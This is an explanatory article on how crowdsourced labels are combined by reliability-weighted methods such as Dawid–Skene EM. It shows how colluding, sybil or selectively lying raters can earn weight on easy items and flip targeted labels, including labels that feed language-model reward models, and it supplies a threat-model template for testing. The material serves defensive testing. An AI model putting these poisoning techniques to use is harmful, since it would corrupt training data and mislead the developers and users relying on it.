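# Adversarial, colluding and fake raters against estimates of rater reliability

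## How agreement between raters becomes voting weight

Organisations that need labelled data usually send each item (an image, a sentence, a pair of model answers to compare) to several people, because each of them makes mistakes and an authoritative answer is often unavailable. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from cancer screening. Only a biopsy can settle whether a suspicious region on a scan is malignant, but a biopsy is expensive, invasive and possibly dangerous, so developers of diagnostic software often collect several radiologists' opinions instead. An aggregation method then combines the labels on each item into a single consensus label.

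The simplest way to combine raters' answers is a majority vote. Since the 1970s, statisticians have also had methods that estimate each rater's accuracy from how raters agree with one another, without an answer key, and give more weight to the accurate raters. This weight is called a reliability weight. These methods assume that raters try to answer correctly and make errors at some rate. A rater who wants a particular outcome may instead answer some items accurately to gain weight, then use that weight to influence the results on others. Whether this succeeds depends on how the method calculates weight from agreement.

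### What equal votes waste

Suppose one rater is right on 95% of items and four others are right on 60%, all erring independently. A majority vote of the five is right about 80% of the time, while copying the best rater would be right 95% of the time. Majority voting ignores the difference in reliability between raters, which is why *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, calls the equal treatment of raters the method's biggest limitation.

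Raykar and colleagues compared majority voting with their weighted method on 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy results. They simulated one expert and seven novices, and scored each method by AUC, the chance that a malignant region gets a higher score than a benign one. Majority voting reached 0.872 and the weighted method 0.967. This is close to a best case for the weighted method, because the simulated radiologists erred exactly as it assumes. The gap was smaller with four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, where majority voting reached 0.937 and the weighted method 0.944.

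Weighting therefore helps most where raters differ a lot in reliability, and it requires knowing which raters are reliable. One way to find out is to mix in gold questions, items whose answers the requester already knows. The methods below estimate reliability without gold questions.

### Two models of a rater

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from patient records, where many entries contain errors and the patient's true response may be unavailable. According to the guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, the original raters were doctors reporting on patient histories, and the same model can also be used for diagnostic tests.

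In the one-coin model, the simplest version, rater $i$ has a single accuracy $p_i$, which is the probability of giving any item the right label, whatever that label is.

The two-parameter model allows the two kinds of mistake to differ. Write $y_j$ for the true label of item $j$ (0 or 1) and $x_{ij}$ for the label that rater $i$ gives it. Then

$$\alpha_i = P(x_{ij}=1 \mid y_j=1), \qquad \beta_i = P(x_{ij}=0 \mid y_j=0).$$

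In medicine these are called the sensitivity and the specificity. The prevalence $\pi$ is the share of items whose true label is 1. With more than two labels, a table of error rates called the confusion matrix replaces the pair $(\alpha_i,\beta_i)$. Li and Yu (2014) warn in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that the full table often overfits small datasets.

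The choice of model matters for lazy raters. If 80% of items are truly 1, a rater who always answers "1" has an accuracy of 0.8 in the one-coin model and looks fairly reliable. In the two-parameter model, the same rater has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which shows that the labels carry no information.

### The log-odds weight

Take the one-coin model, suppose for the moment that the accuracies are known and that both labels are equally common, and consider one item. If the raters err independently, Bayes' rule gives the odds that its true label is 1:

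$$\frac{P(y=1\mid \text{labels})}{P(y=0\mid \text{labels})} = \prod_{i\,:\,x_i=1}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i\,:\,x_i=0}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Every rater who said 1 adds $w_i$ and every rater who said 0 subtracts it, where

$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The consensus label is 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. No other rule makes fewer errors on average under these conditions. Nitzan and Paroush proved this in 1982, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short argument for it. The labels on an item split the raters into two groups, one right and one wrong. Any rule has to choose between the groups, and the weighted vote always chooses the one more likely to be right.

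| Accuracy $p$ | Odds of being right | Log-odds weight | Linear weight $2p-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 0.98 |

A rater at 0.95 outvotes two raters at 0.8 who agree with each other (2.77 together), and also seven at 0.6 (2.84). The weight rises fastest at the top of the accuracy range. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65, more than the whole weight of a rater at 0.8, and at an accuracy of exactly 1 the weight is infinite. Berend and Kontorovich point out that an accuracy estimated from few answers can easily be exactly 0 or 1. When little is known about each rater, they instead use $\hat p_i-\tfrac12$, where $\hat p_i$ is the estimated accuracy. This matches the last column up to a factor of two. Li and Yu reach the same linear weight by minimising a bound on the error rate.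 Under it, two agreeing raters at 0.8 outvote one at 0.95. The choice of formula matters for manipulation because the linear one limits how much weight a rater can gain from a perfect record.

Raykar and colleagues show that, in the two-parameter model, switching a rater's label from 0 to 1 changes the log-odds by $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+\ln\frac{\beta_i}{1-\beta_i}$. If a rater says "1" on nine items in ten regardless of the truth, the two terms cancel and the rater's weight is zero.

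### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The raters' accuracies are unknown. We could estimate them by counting each rater's mistakes if we knew the true labels, and we could infer the labels by the weighted vote if we knew the accuracies. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between these two steps, using the current estimate of one to update the other. Let $q_j$ be the current probability that item $j$ is truly 1. A common starting value is the share of raters who labelled the item 1.

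The M-step re-estimates accuracies from labels. For the one-coin model, with the sum running over the $m_i$ items that rater $i$ labelled,

$$p_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j\big[x_{ij}\,q_j+(1-x_{ij})(1-q_j)\big].$$

In words, a rater's accuracy is the average probability, on present beliefs, that the rater's labels are right. The E-step then re-estimates the labels from the accuracies:

$$\ln\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}=\sum_i(2x_{ij}-1)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

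which is the weighted vote again, with a probability in place of a verdict. In the two-parameter version, which Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set out before they attack it, the M-step is

$$\pi=\frac1m\sum_j q_j,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\sum_j q_j\,x_{ij}}{\sum_j q_j},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\sum_j (1-q_j)(1-x_{ij})}{\sum_j(1-q_j)},$$

with $m$ items in all, and the sums for $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ again over the items that rater $i$ labelled. The E-step is

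$$q_j=\frac{\pi\,a_j}{\pi\,a_j+(1-\pi)\,b_j},\quad a_j=\prod_i\alpha_i^{x_{ij}}(1-\alpha_i)^{1-x_{ij}},\quad b_j=\prod_i\beta_i^{1-x_{ij}}(1-\beta_i)^{x_{ij}}.$$

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. None of these formulas uses the true labels, so "accuracy" means agreement with the current consensus, which favors the answers of raters who already have high weight.

Each round of EM fits the observed labels at least as well as the round before, but EM can settle on a local optimum. Raykar and colleagues suggest restarting it several times from different starting values. An accuracy estimate that reaches 0 or 1 also stays there, so Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, confine the estimates to an interval that stops short of 0 and 1.

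### Two rounds by hand

Zheng and colleagues use a small example with three raters and six items. Each item asks whether two product listings, such as "iPad Two 16GB WiFi White" and "iPad 2nd generation 16GB WiFi White", describe the same product. Only items 1 and 6 are true matches. The lower rows show the one-coin EM starting from vote shares.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
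|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater B | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $q_j$ at the start | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $q_j$ after round 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| $q_j$ after round 2 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Majority voting ties on item 1 and gets item 6 wrong. For the first M-step, rater C's six labels have probabilities 0.50, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33 of being right, which average 0.583. The average is 0.528 for A and 0.533 for B. The resulting weights are 0.11 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.34 for C. On item 6, C's weight of 0.34 exceeds A and B's combined 0.24, so C's label is chosen and all six items are labeled correctly. In round 2, the estimated accuracies change to 0.483 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.569 for C, and the labels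 stay correct.

C earned the extra weight by agreeing with the majority on items 2 to 5, and that weight let C's answer override the majority's on item 6. C was right about item 6, so this corrected the majority's error. The formulas would have produced the same result if C had been lying about that item.

Zheng and colleagues run a different iterative method on this table and also recover all six labels. The method's final quality scores are 16.09 for C, 0.29 for B and nearly zero for A, so C alone decides every item.

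### All right or all wrong

Replacing every true label with its opposite and every accuracy $p_i$ with $1-p_i$ leaves the likelihood of the observed labels unchanged, so no number of labels can distinguish the two versions. For example, a rater who gave the right answer with probability 0.8 still gives that same answer with probability 0.8, but it now counts as wrong. (In the two-parameter model, the swap sends $\alpha_i$ to $1-\beta_i$, $\beta_i$ to $1-\alpha_i$ and $\pi$ to $1-\pi$.) Gao and Zhou accordingly prove that their estimate approaches either the true labels or their exact opposites. To choose between them, they assume that the raters' average accuracy exceeds one half, and they flip all the estimates if the estimated average does not.

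The table of product listings shows how much that choice can matter. A's estimated accuracy fell below one half in round 2, and from then on each of A's labels counts as evidence for the opposite label, which pushes the estimate down further. By round 5 the estimate is 0.41 and items 4 and 5 have switched to the wrong label. At convergence, EM puts A's accuracy at 0, B's at 0.8 and C's at 0.67. These average 0.49, so Gao and Zhou's rule flips every label, and the consensus then matches A's answers, which are right on two items out of six. The likelihood of this solution is 2.4 times that of the true labels combined with the raters' true accuracies, so it is not a numerical accident.

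Six items are too few for any guarantee. Gao and Zhou's theorem requires at least $n^2\ln m$ items for $n$ raters and $m$ items, which is about 16 here. Li and Yu found that EM comes close to the ideal weighted vote when most raters beat chance, but two of the three raters here are wrong more often than right. Still, this result occurred without any cheating, and the good fit to the labels did not indicate a problem.

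### The assumptions

Gao and Zhou construct a case in which most raters answer at random, so majority voting fails, but the Dawid–Skene estimate still converges quickly on the truth. They add that majority voting is robust when the model is wrong, while the Dawid–Skene estimate is sensitive to such errors. The model is wrong if any of its four assumptions fails.

Bayes' rule can multiply one factor per rater only if raters err independently, given the true label. Berend and Kontorovich identify this as the truly restrictive assumption behind the optimal weight. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends it by arguing that crowd workers generally do not know one another and often live far apart. Even honest raters violate it, though. Raykar and colleagues note that nearly all radiologists agree on an advanced cancer because it is easy to see. Deliberate copying does more damage. If a person with an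 accuracy of 0.8 opens a second account and repeats the same labels, their total voting weight rises from 1.39 to 2.77, even though the second account adds no information. The two accounts also agree on every item, which raises the estimated accuracy of both.

*A rater's accuracy does not depend on the item.* Raykar and colleagues concede that this assumption is not entirely true, since some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion. Later models relax it. One that Zheng and colleagues review sets the chance of a right answer at $1/(1+e^{-d_j s_i})$, where $s_i$ is the rater's skill and a larger $d_j$ means an easier item. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) presents a Bayesian model for items that vary in difficulty. Such a difficulty term makes every competent rater less accurate on the same hard items, so it cannot represent a rater who chooses which items to get wrong.

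*Raters are better than chance on average.* Resolving the label swap requires this assumption, and so does majority voting. Li and Yu prove that under the one-coin model, as the number of raters grows, a majority vote tends to get every item right if average accuracy is above chance and every item wrong if it is below.

Estimates of rater reliability assume that each item has a true label. A scan either shows a cancer or it does not, although Raykar and colleagues admit that even a biopsy is sometimes inconclusive. It is less clear that a language model's answers have true labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses a DeepMind project that asked raters whether an answer broke a stated rule, which looks like detecting an objective fact. It also discusses an Anthropic project that mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. If honest raters differ because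 they value different things, estimated accuracy measures how close a rater is to the prevailing opinion, and a minority with settled views looks just like a group of bad raters.

### From labels to reward models

Developers of language models ask raters to pick the better of two answers, then fit a reward model whose scores predict these choices. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the usual Bradley–Terry form, in which each comparison contributes a loss of $-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $r$ is an answer's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting each rater's share of that loss by reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies reliability weights when training the language model directly on the comparisons.

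According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, models of differences between raters commonly give each rater a single number that stays the same in every context. The review describes this as a limitation.

### Careless, adversarial, colluding and sybil raters

A careless rater answers without paying much attention to the item, often to get paid quickly. If the labels are random, the rater's estimated accuracy drifts towards one half and their weight towards zero. These methods handle this case best.

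An adversarial rater chooses labels to change the consensus. This definition is based on purpose because accuracy is a poor guide to whether a rater is adversarial. A rater who is wrong 95% of the time has a weight of −2.94, and Gao and Zhou observe that such raters provide usable information once the method inverts their answers. An adversary who understands this will be right on most items. Miao and colleagues design attackers that agree with honest raters wherever they are unlikely to overturn the consensus, which keeps the attackers' estimated reliability high.

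Colluding raters are different people who coordinate their labels, while sybil accounts belong to one party who presents them as different people. Both form a bloc, a set of accounts whose errors are not independent. Miao and colleagues allow their attacker to "recruit or create" the accounts, and the estimator treats both kinds alike because it uses only the table of labels. The difference matters for defenses outside the estimator, such as identity checks, which can stop one person from opening fifty accounts but cannot stop fifty real people from agreeing on their answers beforehand.

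## Defining the attack to be tested

A labelling scheme may withstand one attacker and fail against another with the same number of accounts, so a test needs a threat model, which is a written description of what the attacker wants and can do. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by goal, knowledge and strategy. It treats the number of attacking accounts as an experimental setting and leaves raters who change their behaviour over time to future work. For a paid labelling job, the threat model should cover both the number of accounts and changes in behaviour. Strategy largely follows from the rest, which leaves four choices: goal, knowledge, resources and timing.

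Suppose a company buys labels for 10,000 comparisons, each between two model answers. It hires 250 raters, who label 200 comparisons each, so every comparison gets five labels. In 100 of the comparisons, the user asked which painkiller to take, and one answer recommends a particular brand. The company trains a reward model on the consensus labels.

### Goal

Write $\hat y_j$ for the consensus label of item $j$, with $y_j$ the true label as before. An untargeted attacker wants as many wrong consensus labels as possible, while a targeted attacker cares only about a chosen set of items $T$:

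$$\text{untargeted: } \max \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf 1[\hat y_j \neq y_j], \qquad \text{targeted: } \max \sum_{j\in T} \mathbf 1[\hat y_j \neq y_j].$$

A competitor who wants to make the company's reward model useless carries out an untargeted attack. A marketing agency that wants the model to favour one brand of painkiller carries out a targeted one, in which $T$ is the 100 painkiller comparisons. Many dishonest raters have neither aim and only want to be paid for work they have not done. Tahmasebian and colleagues classify these spammers, who submit random answers, separately from attackers.

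What the test should count also depends on the attack's goal. Earlier work counted the labels that changed when the attackers joined. Tahmasebian and colleagues instead count errors against the true labels, because some of those changes correct a wrong label. That works for product listings. For preference comparisons, which may have no true label, *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) takes the majority opinion of the whole population as the truth. The marketing agency wants labels to move towards its brand, whether or not they are correct by either standard, so a test of its attack should count the target labels that move in that direction.

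### Knowledge

Attackers with the least knowledge, such as a contractor working alone, know only the items on their own screens. Tahmasebian and colleagues call this black-box. Raters who post screenshots of their comparisons and answers in a group chat also know some of the other labels (gray-box). An employee of the labelling company who can download the whole table of labels and knows how the company combines them has full knowledge (white-box).

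An attacker with little knowledge has to follow a simple rule. In the untargeted version that Tahmasebian and colleagues simulate, each false account answers correctly with some probability, to disguise itself, and incorrectly otherwise. In the targeted version, the accounts lie on the target items and answer truthfully on all others. Both versions require the attacker to be able to tell which answer is right. An attacker with full knowledge can instead search for the answers that change the most consensus labels while keeping the false accounts' estimated reliability high. Tahmasebian and colleagues doubt that this is a realistic threat to crowdsourcing, because the attacker would need every other rater's answers.

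Full knowledge of the labels may be rare, but a company should not rely on keeping its procedures secret. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the labelling company Scale AI ran client projects from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Business Insider reporters read 85 of these documents, at least seven of which were confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. An attacker who does not know the aggregation method can also rehearse on Dawid–Skene, whose formulas are public.

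### Resources

Papers usually state the attacker's strength as a share of accounts. Tahmasebian and colleagues vary it from 10% to 60% and regard anything up to 30% as realistic. One of their datasets has 176 honest raters, so reaching 30% means adding about 75 false accounts to them. In a job that pays for exactly five labels per comparison, false accounts would instead take honest raters' places, so each item would have fewer honest labels than in their simulation.

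Attackers' share of the accounts can differ from their share of the labels. If a tenth of the accounts each label three times as many items as the others do, they supply a quarter of the labels. Without a cap on labels per account, a small group of attackers can be enough to corrupt the results. Jagabathula and colleagues consider a job in which a fixed number of honest raters label each item and never make a mistake. If the attacker has one more account than that number, and each of the attacker's accounts mislabels every item, both majority voting and EM get every item wrong.

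Who chooses the items also matters a great deal. Suppose the marketing agency controls 25 of the 250 accounts. If the platform assigns comparisons at random, each account meets about two of the 100 painkiller comparisons, and on average the agency holds three of the five places on fewer than one of the 100. If raters can pick their comparisons, the agency can take three places on all 100 with 12 labels from each account, leaving each account 188 labels to make it look honest.

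Random assignment still leaves the agency some influence. About 41 of the 100 comparisons would have at least one of the agency's accounts among the five raters. Where the honest raters are evenly split, one label can decide the result.

### Timing

Dawid–Skene does not depend on the order of answers within a batch. It computes each rater's accuracy from the whole batch at once, so an account that lies on its first ten items gets the same weight as one that lies on its last ten.

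This changes if the company carries weights over from one batch to the next. An account can then answer honestly in January and February and lie in March, when its weight depends mostly on the earlier work. Jagabathula and colleagues mention a lazy version of this, in which raters label the first few items carefully and the rest at random. Repeated rounds also let attackers learn from which of their accounts the platform blocks.

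### The sophisticated adversary

Jagabathula and colleagues use the word "adversary" more broadly than usual, to mean any rater whose labels do not follow the probabilistic model of an honest rater, including one who lazily gives every item the same label. Their sophisticated adversaries deliberately try to change as many consensus labels as possible. They collude, have unlimited computing power, know the honest raters' labels before choosing their own, and can follow any strategy. This definition suits public rating sites, where users choose what to rate and can see everyone else's ratings, so Jagabathula and colleagues do not restrict which items the attackers label.

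This attack assumes the worst case for the attackers' knowledge and strategy, so a guarantee that holds against it also covers the contractor with a group chat. No method can fully meet that standard, because such attackers can always make some labels unrecoverable. However, the attack does not target particular items. A proof that no strategy can change more than 150 of the 10,000 consensus labels would apply to the marketing agency too, but it would still allow the agency to win all 100 of the comparisons it wants. Such a guarantee protects a chosen set of items only if the number of changes it allows is well below the size of the set.

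### What has happened on labelling platforms

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the trade in accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform where contractors write and assess material for training chatbots. Traders in Facebook groups also offer accounts on CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so an account registered in Europe or the United States earns far more than one registered in Kenya or India. Some workers in poorer countries buy a higher-paying account, while others work on someone else's and split the pay with the owner.

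To test how this works, one reporter posed as a Spanish resident. A trader with a Kenyan phone number began to open an Outlier account in his name, using a proxy that made the connection appear to come from a home in Spain. Outlier texted the Spanish number and asked for a photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. They then advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed terms with them. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him 50%, and another sent images from an Italian account.

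The scale of the trade is much less certain. The Kenyan trader claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work, and another man said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his, though both had something to sell. When the reporters tried to buy an account, they paid $100 in two instalments, were asked for $50 more and never received the account. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which draws on an investigation by Business Insider, reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, about 40 of which were later removed. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

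Jagabathula and colleagues argued in 2017 that paid work makes sybil accounts harder to create, because an attacker would have to forge credit cards or bank accounts. The trade in accounts weakens that argument, since a buyer does not need to forge anything if a real person has supplied the documents.

Accounts that passed the checks also appear to have submitted worthless work. Futurism reports on internal Scale AI documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, about a programme that was supposed to supply Google with subject experts. Spammers flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024, and the documents describe their spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Many of the spammers were still paid. However, a platform's accusations do not prove fraud. The files that TechRepublic describes include lists of workers marked as cheating, but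 also a list of contractors who had been "mistakenly banned".

Coordinated attacks on chosen items have also happened, but the cases that Jagabathula and colleagues cite come from public rating sites. Users of the link-sharing site Digg raised the popularity of advertisements and phishing articles, and groups of reviewers on Amazon worked together on particular products. Attackers often hired these users and reviewers online.

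The attacks on reliability weights themselves come from research papers. Miao and colleagues, Tahmasebian and colleagues, and *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) all show that aggregation methods are vulnerable. Tahmasebian and colleagues used honest labels from real raters on two of the datasets but generated the attackers' labels themselves. Such experiments show that an attack would work under the stated conditions, but not how often anyone attempts it.

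### Why a spam test is not enough

Most misconduct on paid platforms is about money because of how the work is paid. A contractor earns the same whichever answer wins the comparison, so they gain nothing by steering the result, but they can gain a lot by working faster or from a better-paid country. The platforms can add to the pressure to work faster. A freelancer interviewed in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that one client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

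Targeted attacks are probably more common than the reported cases suggest, because an account that lies on two comparisons out of 200 is harder to notice than one that submits gibberish. The table shows how log-odds weighting handles such an account. It assumes that honest raters are right 90% of the time, that the attacking accounts match them on everything except the target items, and that the method estimates accuracy correctly.

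| Account | Accuracy over 200 items | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.900 | 2.20 |
| Wrong on 2 target items | 0.891 | 2.10 |
| Wrong on 12 target items | 0.846 | 1.70 |
| Random answers | 0.500 | 0 |

The targeted attacker keeps most of an honest rater's weight. If the 12 lies succeed, the method counts them as correct and gives the attacker an estimated accuracy of 0.906 and a weight of 2.27, slightly more than an honest rater's.

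A company that tests its scheme by adding random labels is therefore testing the case that reliability weighting handles best. The usual score, accuracy over all items, also hides the damage from targeted attacks, because a targeted attacker's truthful answers can raise the score. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene, one of the most robust methods against simple untargeted attackers, was among the most vulnerable to targeted ones.

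Financial fraud can still make a targeted attack easier, because an attacker can obtain a bloc of raters through the account trade. Fraud can also create a bloc that nobody intended. If several raters paste comparisons into the same chatbot and submit its answers, their mistakes will coincide, as those of duplicate accounts do.

### A threat statement to copy

The statement below describes the marketing agency's attack. Its 25 accounts are fewer than the 40 that one trader said he had lost, and 10% of the pool is well within the range that Tahmasebian and colleagues consider realistic. The comparison with majority voting shows whether the reliability weights make the attack easier. A test for an actual job needs that job's numbers instead.

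| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scheme | The company collects batches of 10,000 comparisons, with five labels on each from a pool of 250 raters. One-coin EM produces the consensus labels, which train a reward model. |
| Goal | The attacker wants the consensus to prefer the answer that recommends brand X in the 100 painkiller comparisons of the third batch, and is indifferent to all other items. |
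| Knowledge | The attacker sees the comparisons that its own accounts label and knows that the company uses one-coin EM. It does not see honest raters' labels or any rater's weight. |
| Resources | The attacker controls 25 of the 250 accounts. Each gives 200 labels per batch, which makes 10% of all labels. The platform assigns items at random and does not let raters skip them. |
| Timing | There are three batches, and weights carry over between them. The accounts may answer honestly in the first two and lie in the third. |
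| Measure | Run the third batch once with the attacker's labels and once with honest labels in their place. Count the painkiller comparisons whose consensus label moves towards brand X. |
| Failure | The scheme fails if more than 5 of the 100 labels move, or if more labels move than under majority voting. |
| Stronger attackers | Repeat the test with accounts that can choose their items, then with an attacker who also sees every honest label before answering. |
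| Not covered | Bribed staff, honest raters' accounts taken over by the attacker, and changes to the text of the comparisons. |

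## Testing whether trust earned on easy items can swing contested ones

A reliability weight sums up a rater's whole record, in which a comparison that everybody agrees on counts as much as one of the painkiller comparisons that the marketing agency wants to win. The agency's accounts can therefore earn weight on items where they have nothing to gain, then use it on the painkiller comparisons.

### Seven raters and one item

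Suppose five honest raters, each with an accuracy of 0.8, label an item. Four get it right and one gets it wrong, the most common split at that accuracy. Two attackers, whose accuracy the method estimates at 0.95, also give the wrong label.

| Rule | For the right label | For the wrong label | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 4 | 3 | Right |
| Log-odds weights | 4 × 1.386 = 5.55 | 1.386 + 2 × 2.944 = 7.28 | Wrong |

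The attackers win if their combined weight exceeds the honest raters' lead, which is the honest raters' weight for the right label minus their weight for the wrong one. The lead here is 3 × 1.386 = 4.16, so each of the two attackers needs a weight above 2.08, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy above 8/9, or 0.889. If the honest raters split 3 to 2, the lead is only 1.39, and a single attacker with an estimated accuracy slightly above 0.8 can overturn it.

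An account can lie on 12 of 200 items and still have a true accuracy of 0.893 if it is right on 95% of the rest. Two such accounts would overturn a 4–1 split even if the method used every rater's exact accuracy.

### How a successful lie raises the attacker's rating

However, Dawid–Skene scores raters against its own consensus. In the example, the log-odds weights give the wrong label a probability of 0.85, so the next M-step credits each attacker with 0.85 of a right answer and each of the four honest raters who were right with only 0.15.

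Suppose the same seven raters label a large batch of items. On 90% of the items, the two attackers answer honestly and are right 95% of the time. On the other 10%, the target items, the honest raters split 4 to 1 for the right label and both attackers lie. The attackers' true accuracy is then 0.855, which is too low for their two votes to overturn a 4–1 split. The table shows how one-coin EM proceeds when it starts from vote shares, with no earlier record for any rater.

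| | Attackers' estimated accuracy | Honest raters' estimated accuracy | Probability of the wrong label on target items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.43 |
| Round 1 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Round 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Round 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Convergence | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The consensus on the target items is right after round 1 and wrong after round 2. By then, the attackers' honest answers have given them enough weight to outvote the honest raters, and EM starts to count their false answers mostly as correct. Its final accuracy estimates are 0.95 for the attackers and 0.74 for the honest raters, whose true accuracy is 0.8. If votes had been weighted by each rater's true accuracy, the right label would have won by 5.55 to 4.94.

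A method that treats each consensus label as true, instead of assigning it a probability, would resist this attack from the same starting point. The majority vote is right on the target items, so every lie counts as an error. The method rates the attackers at about 0.85, and the correct labels remain the consensus. But if the method starts with ratings carried over from an earlier batch, 0.95 for the attackers and 0.8 for the honest raters, the lies become the consensus in the first round and count as correct. This raises the attackers' rating to about 0.96, slightly higher than if they had answered honestly.

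### An attacker that chooses its lies

The attackers above lie on a fixed set of items. Miao and colleagues instead wrote an algorithm that looks for the items on which lying pays best. It chooses the labels of the attacking accounts to maximise

$$\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_j^{\,\text{after}}\neq \hat y_j^{\,\text{before}}\big]+\lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{attackers}}(\alpha_i+\beta_i).$$

The first sum counts the items whose consensus label flips when the attackers join. The second adds up the attackers' estimated accuracies in the two-parameter model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The experiments used $\lambda=1$.

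The attacker must run Dawid–Skene to find out how many items a set of lies will flip, because the lies also change every rater's estimated accuracy. This makes the attack a two-level optimisation problem, with the estimator's search for the best-fitting accuracies inside the attacker's maximisation. Miao and colleagues alternate between running EM with the attackers' labels held fixed and adjusting those labels slightly to improve the attacker's objective. To allow small adjustments, they treat each label as a probability and replace the count of flips with a smooth curve, then round the labels to 0 or 1 at the end. This search can miss the best attack, so a stronger attacker might do more damage than they measured.

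Two simpler attacks served as comparisons. In one, the accounts answered at random. In the other, they submitted the opposite of the honest raters' consensus on every item. Dawid–Skene rated the random accounts at around 0.5 and the inverting accounts far lower, so neither attack had much effect. The accounts that lied selectively received high ratings, even compared with the honest raters.

The experiments added simulated attackers to real labels from three datasets. Raters had judged whether a smile showed real enjoyment (a Duchenne smile), whether two listings described the same product, and whether a tweet was positive about a company.

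| Dataset | Items | Honest raters | Honest labels per item | Consensus labels flipped when 27% of raters attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duchenne smiles | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 | Nearly 50% |
| Products | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | At most about 30% |
| Sentiment | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | At most about 2% |

Very small attacks also worked on the smile data. Two accounts that each gave 250 labels, fewer than the average honest rater, flipped more than 10% of the items (over 213). Some of these flips may have been on items the attackers never labelled, because the attack also changes the weights of honest raters.

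Part of the explanation is that the smile data are unusually easy to attack. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, who collected the labels, say in *Whose Vote Should Count More* that even certified experts find the distinction difficult. The majority vote of paid raters matched the experts on only 72% of the 160 images that experts had also labelled. Many items were therefore probably contested before any attack, and some of the flips may have corrected a wrong label.

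### Why the tweets were harder to flip

A close split is rare when a tweet has 20 honest labels. The table shows how often two attackers who always lie can produce a wrong label or a tie, if honest raters are right 80% of the time and err independently. The figures include items the honest raters would have got wrong by themselves. In the last column, the method rates the attackers at 0.95, so their two votes count as much as 4.2 honest votes.

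| Honest labels per item | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 100% |
| 5 | 26% | 67% |
| 20 | 1% | 3% |

Miao and colleagues did not vary the number of labels within a single dataset, so the tweets may also have been harder to attack because they were easier to judge. Still, extra labels are a cheap defence when the company knows which items an attacker would target. Raising the 100 painkiller comparisons from five labels to 20 would add 1,500 labels to a batch of 50,000. The agency, with 10% of accounts, would then supply about two of the 20 labels on each comparison.

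### How much the attacker has to see

The results above assume that the attacker sees every honest label before choosing its own. Miao and colleagues argue that an attacker could get the labels by eavesdropping on the traffic between raters and the platform. This is a strong assumption for a commercial labelling job.

They also tested an attacker with less knowledge, who sees the honest labels on only a share of the items, from 30% upwards, and labels only those items. About 3% of the raters were attackers. The optimised attack beat both simpler attacks at every level of knowledge, and its margin grew with the share. On the smile data, the attackers' accounts kept their high ratings even at 30%. However, this attacker still sees all the honest labels on every item it labels, while the marketing agency sees no honest labels at all.

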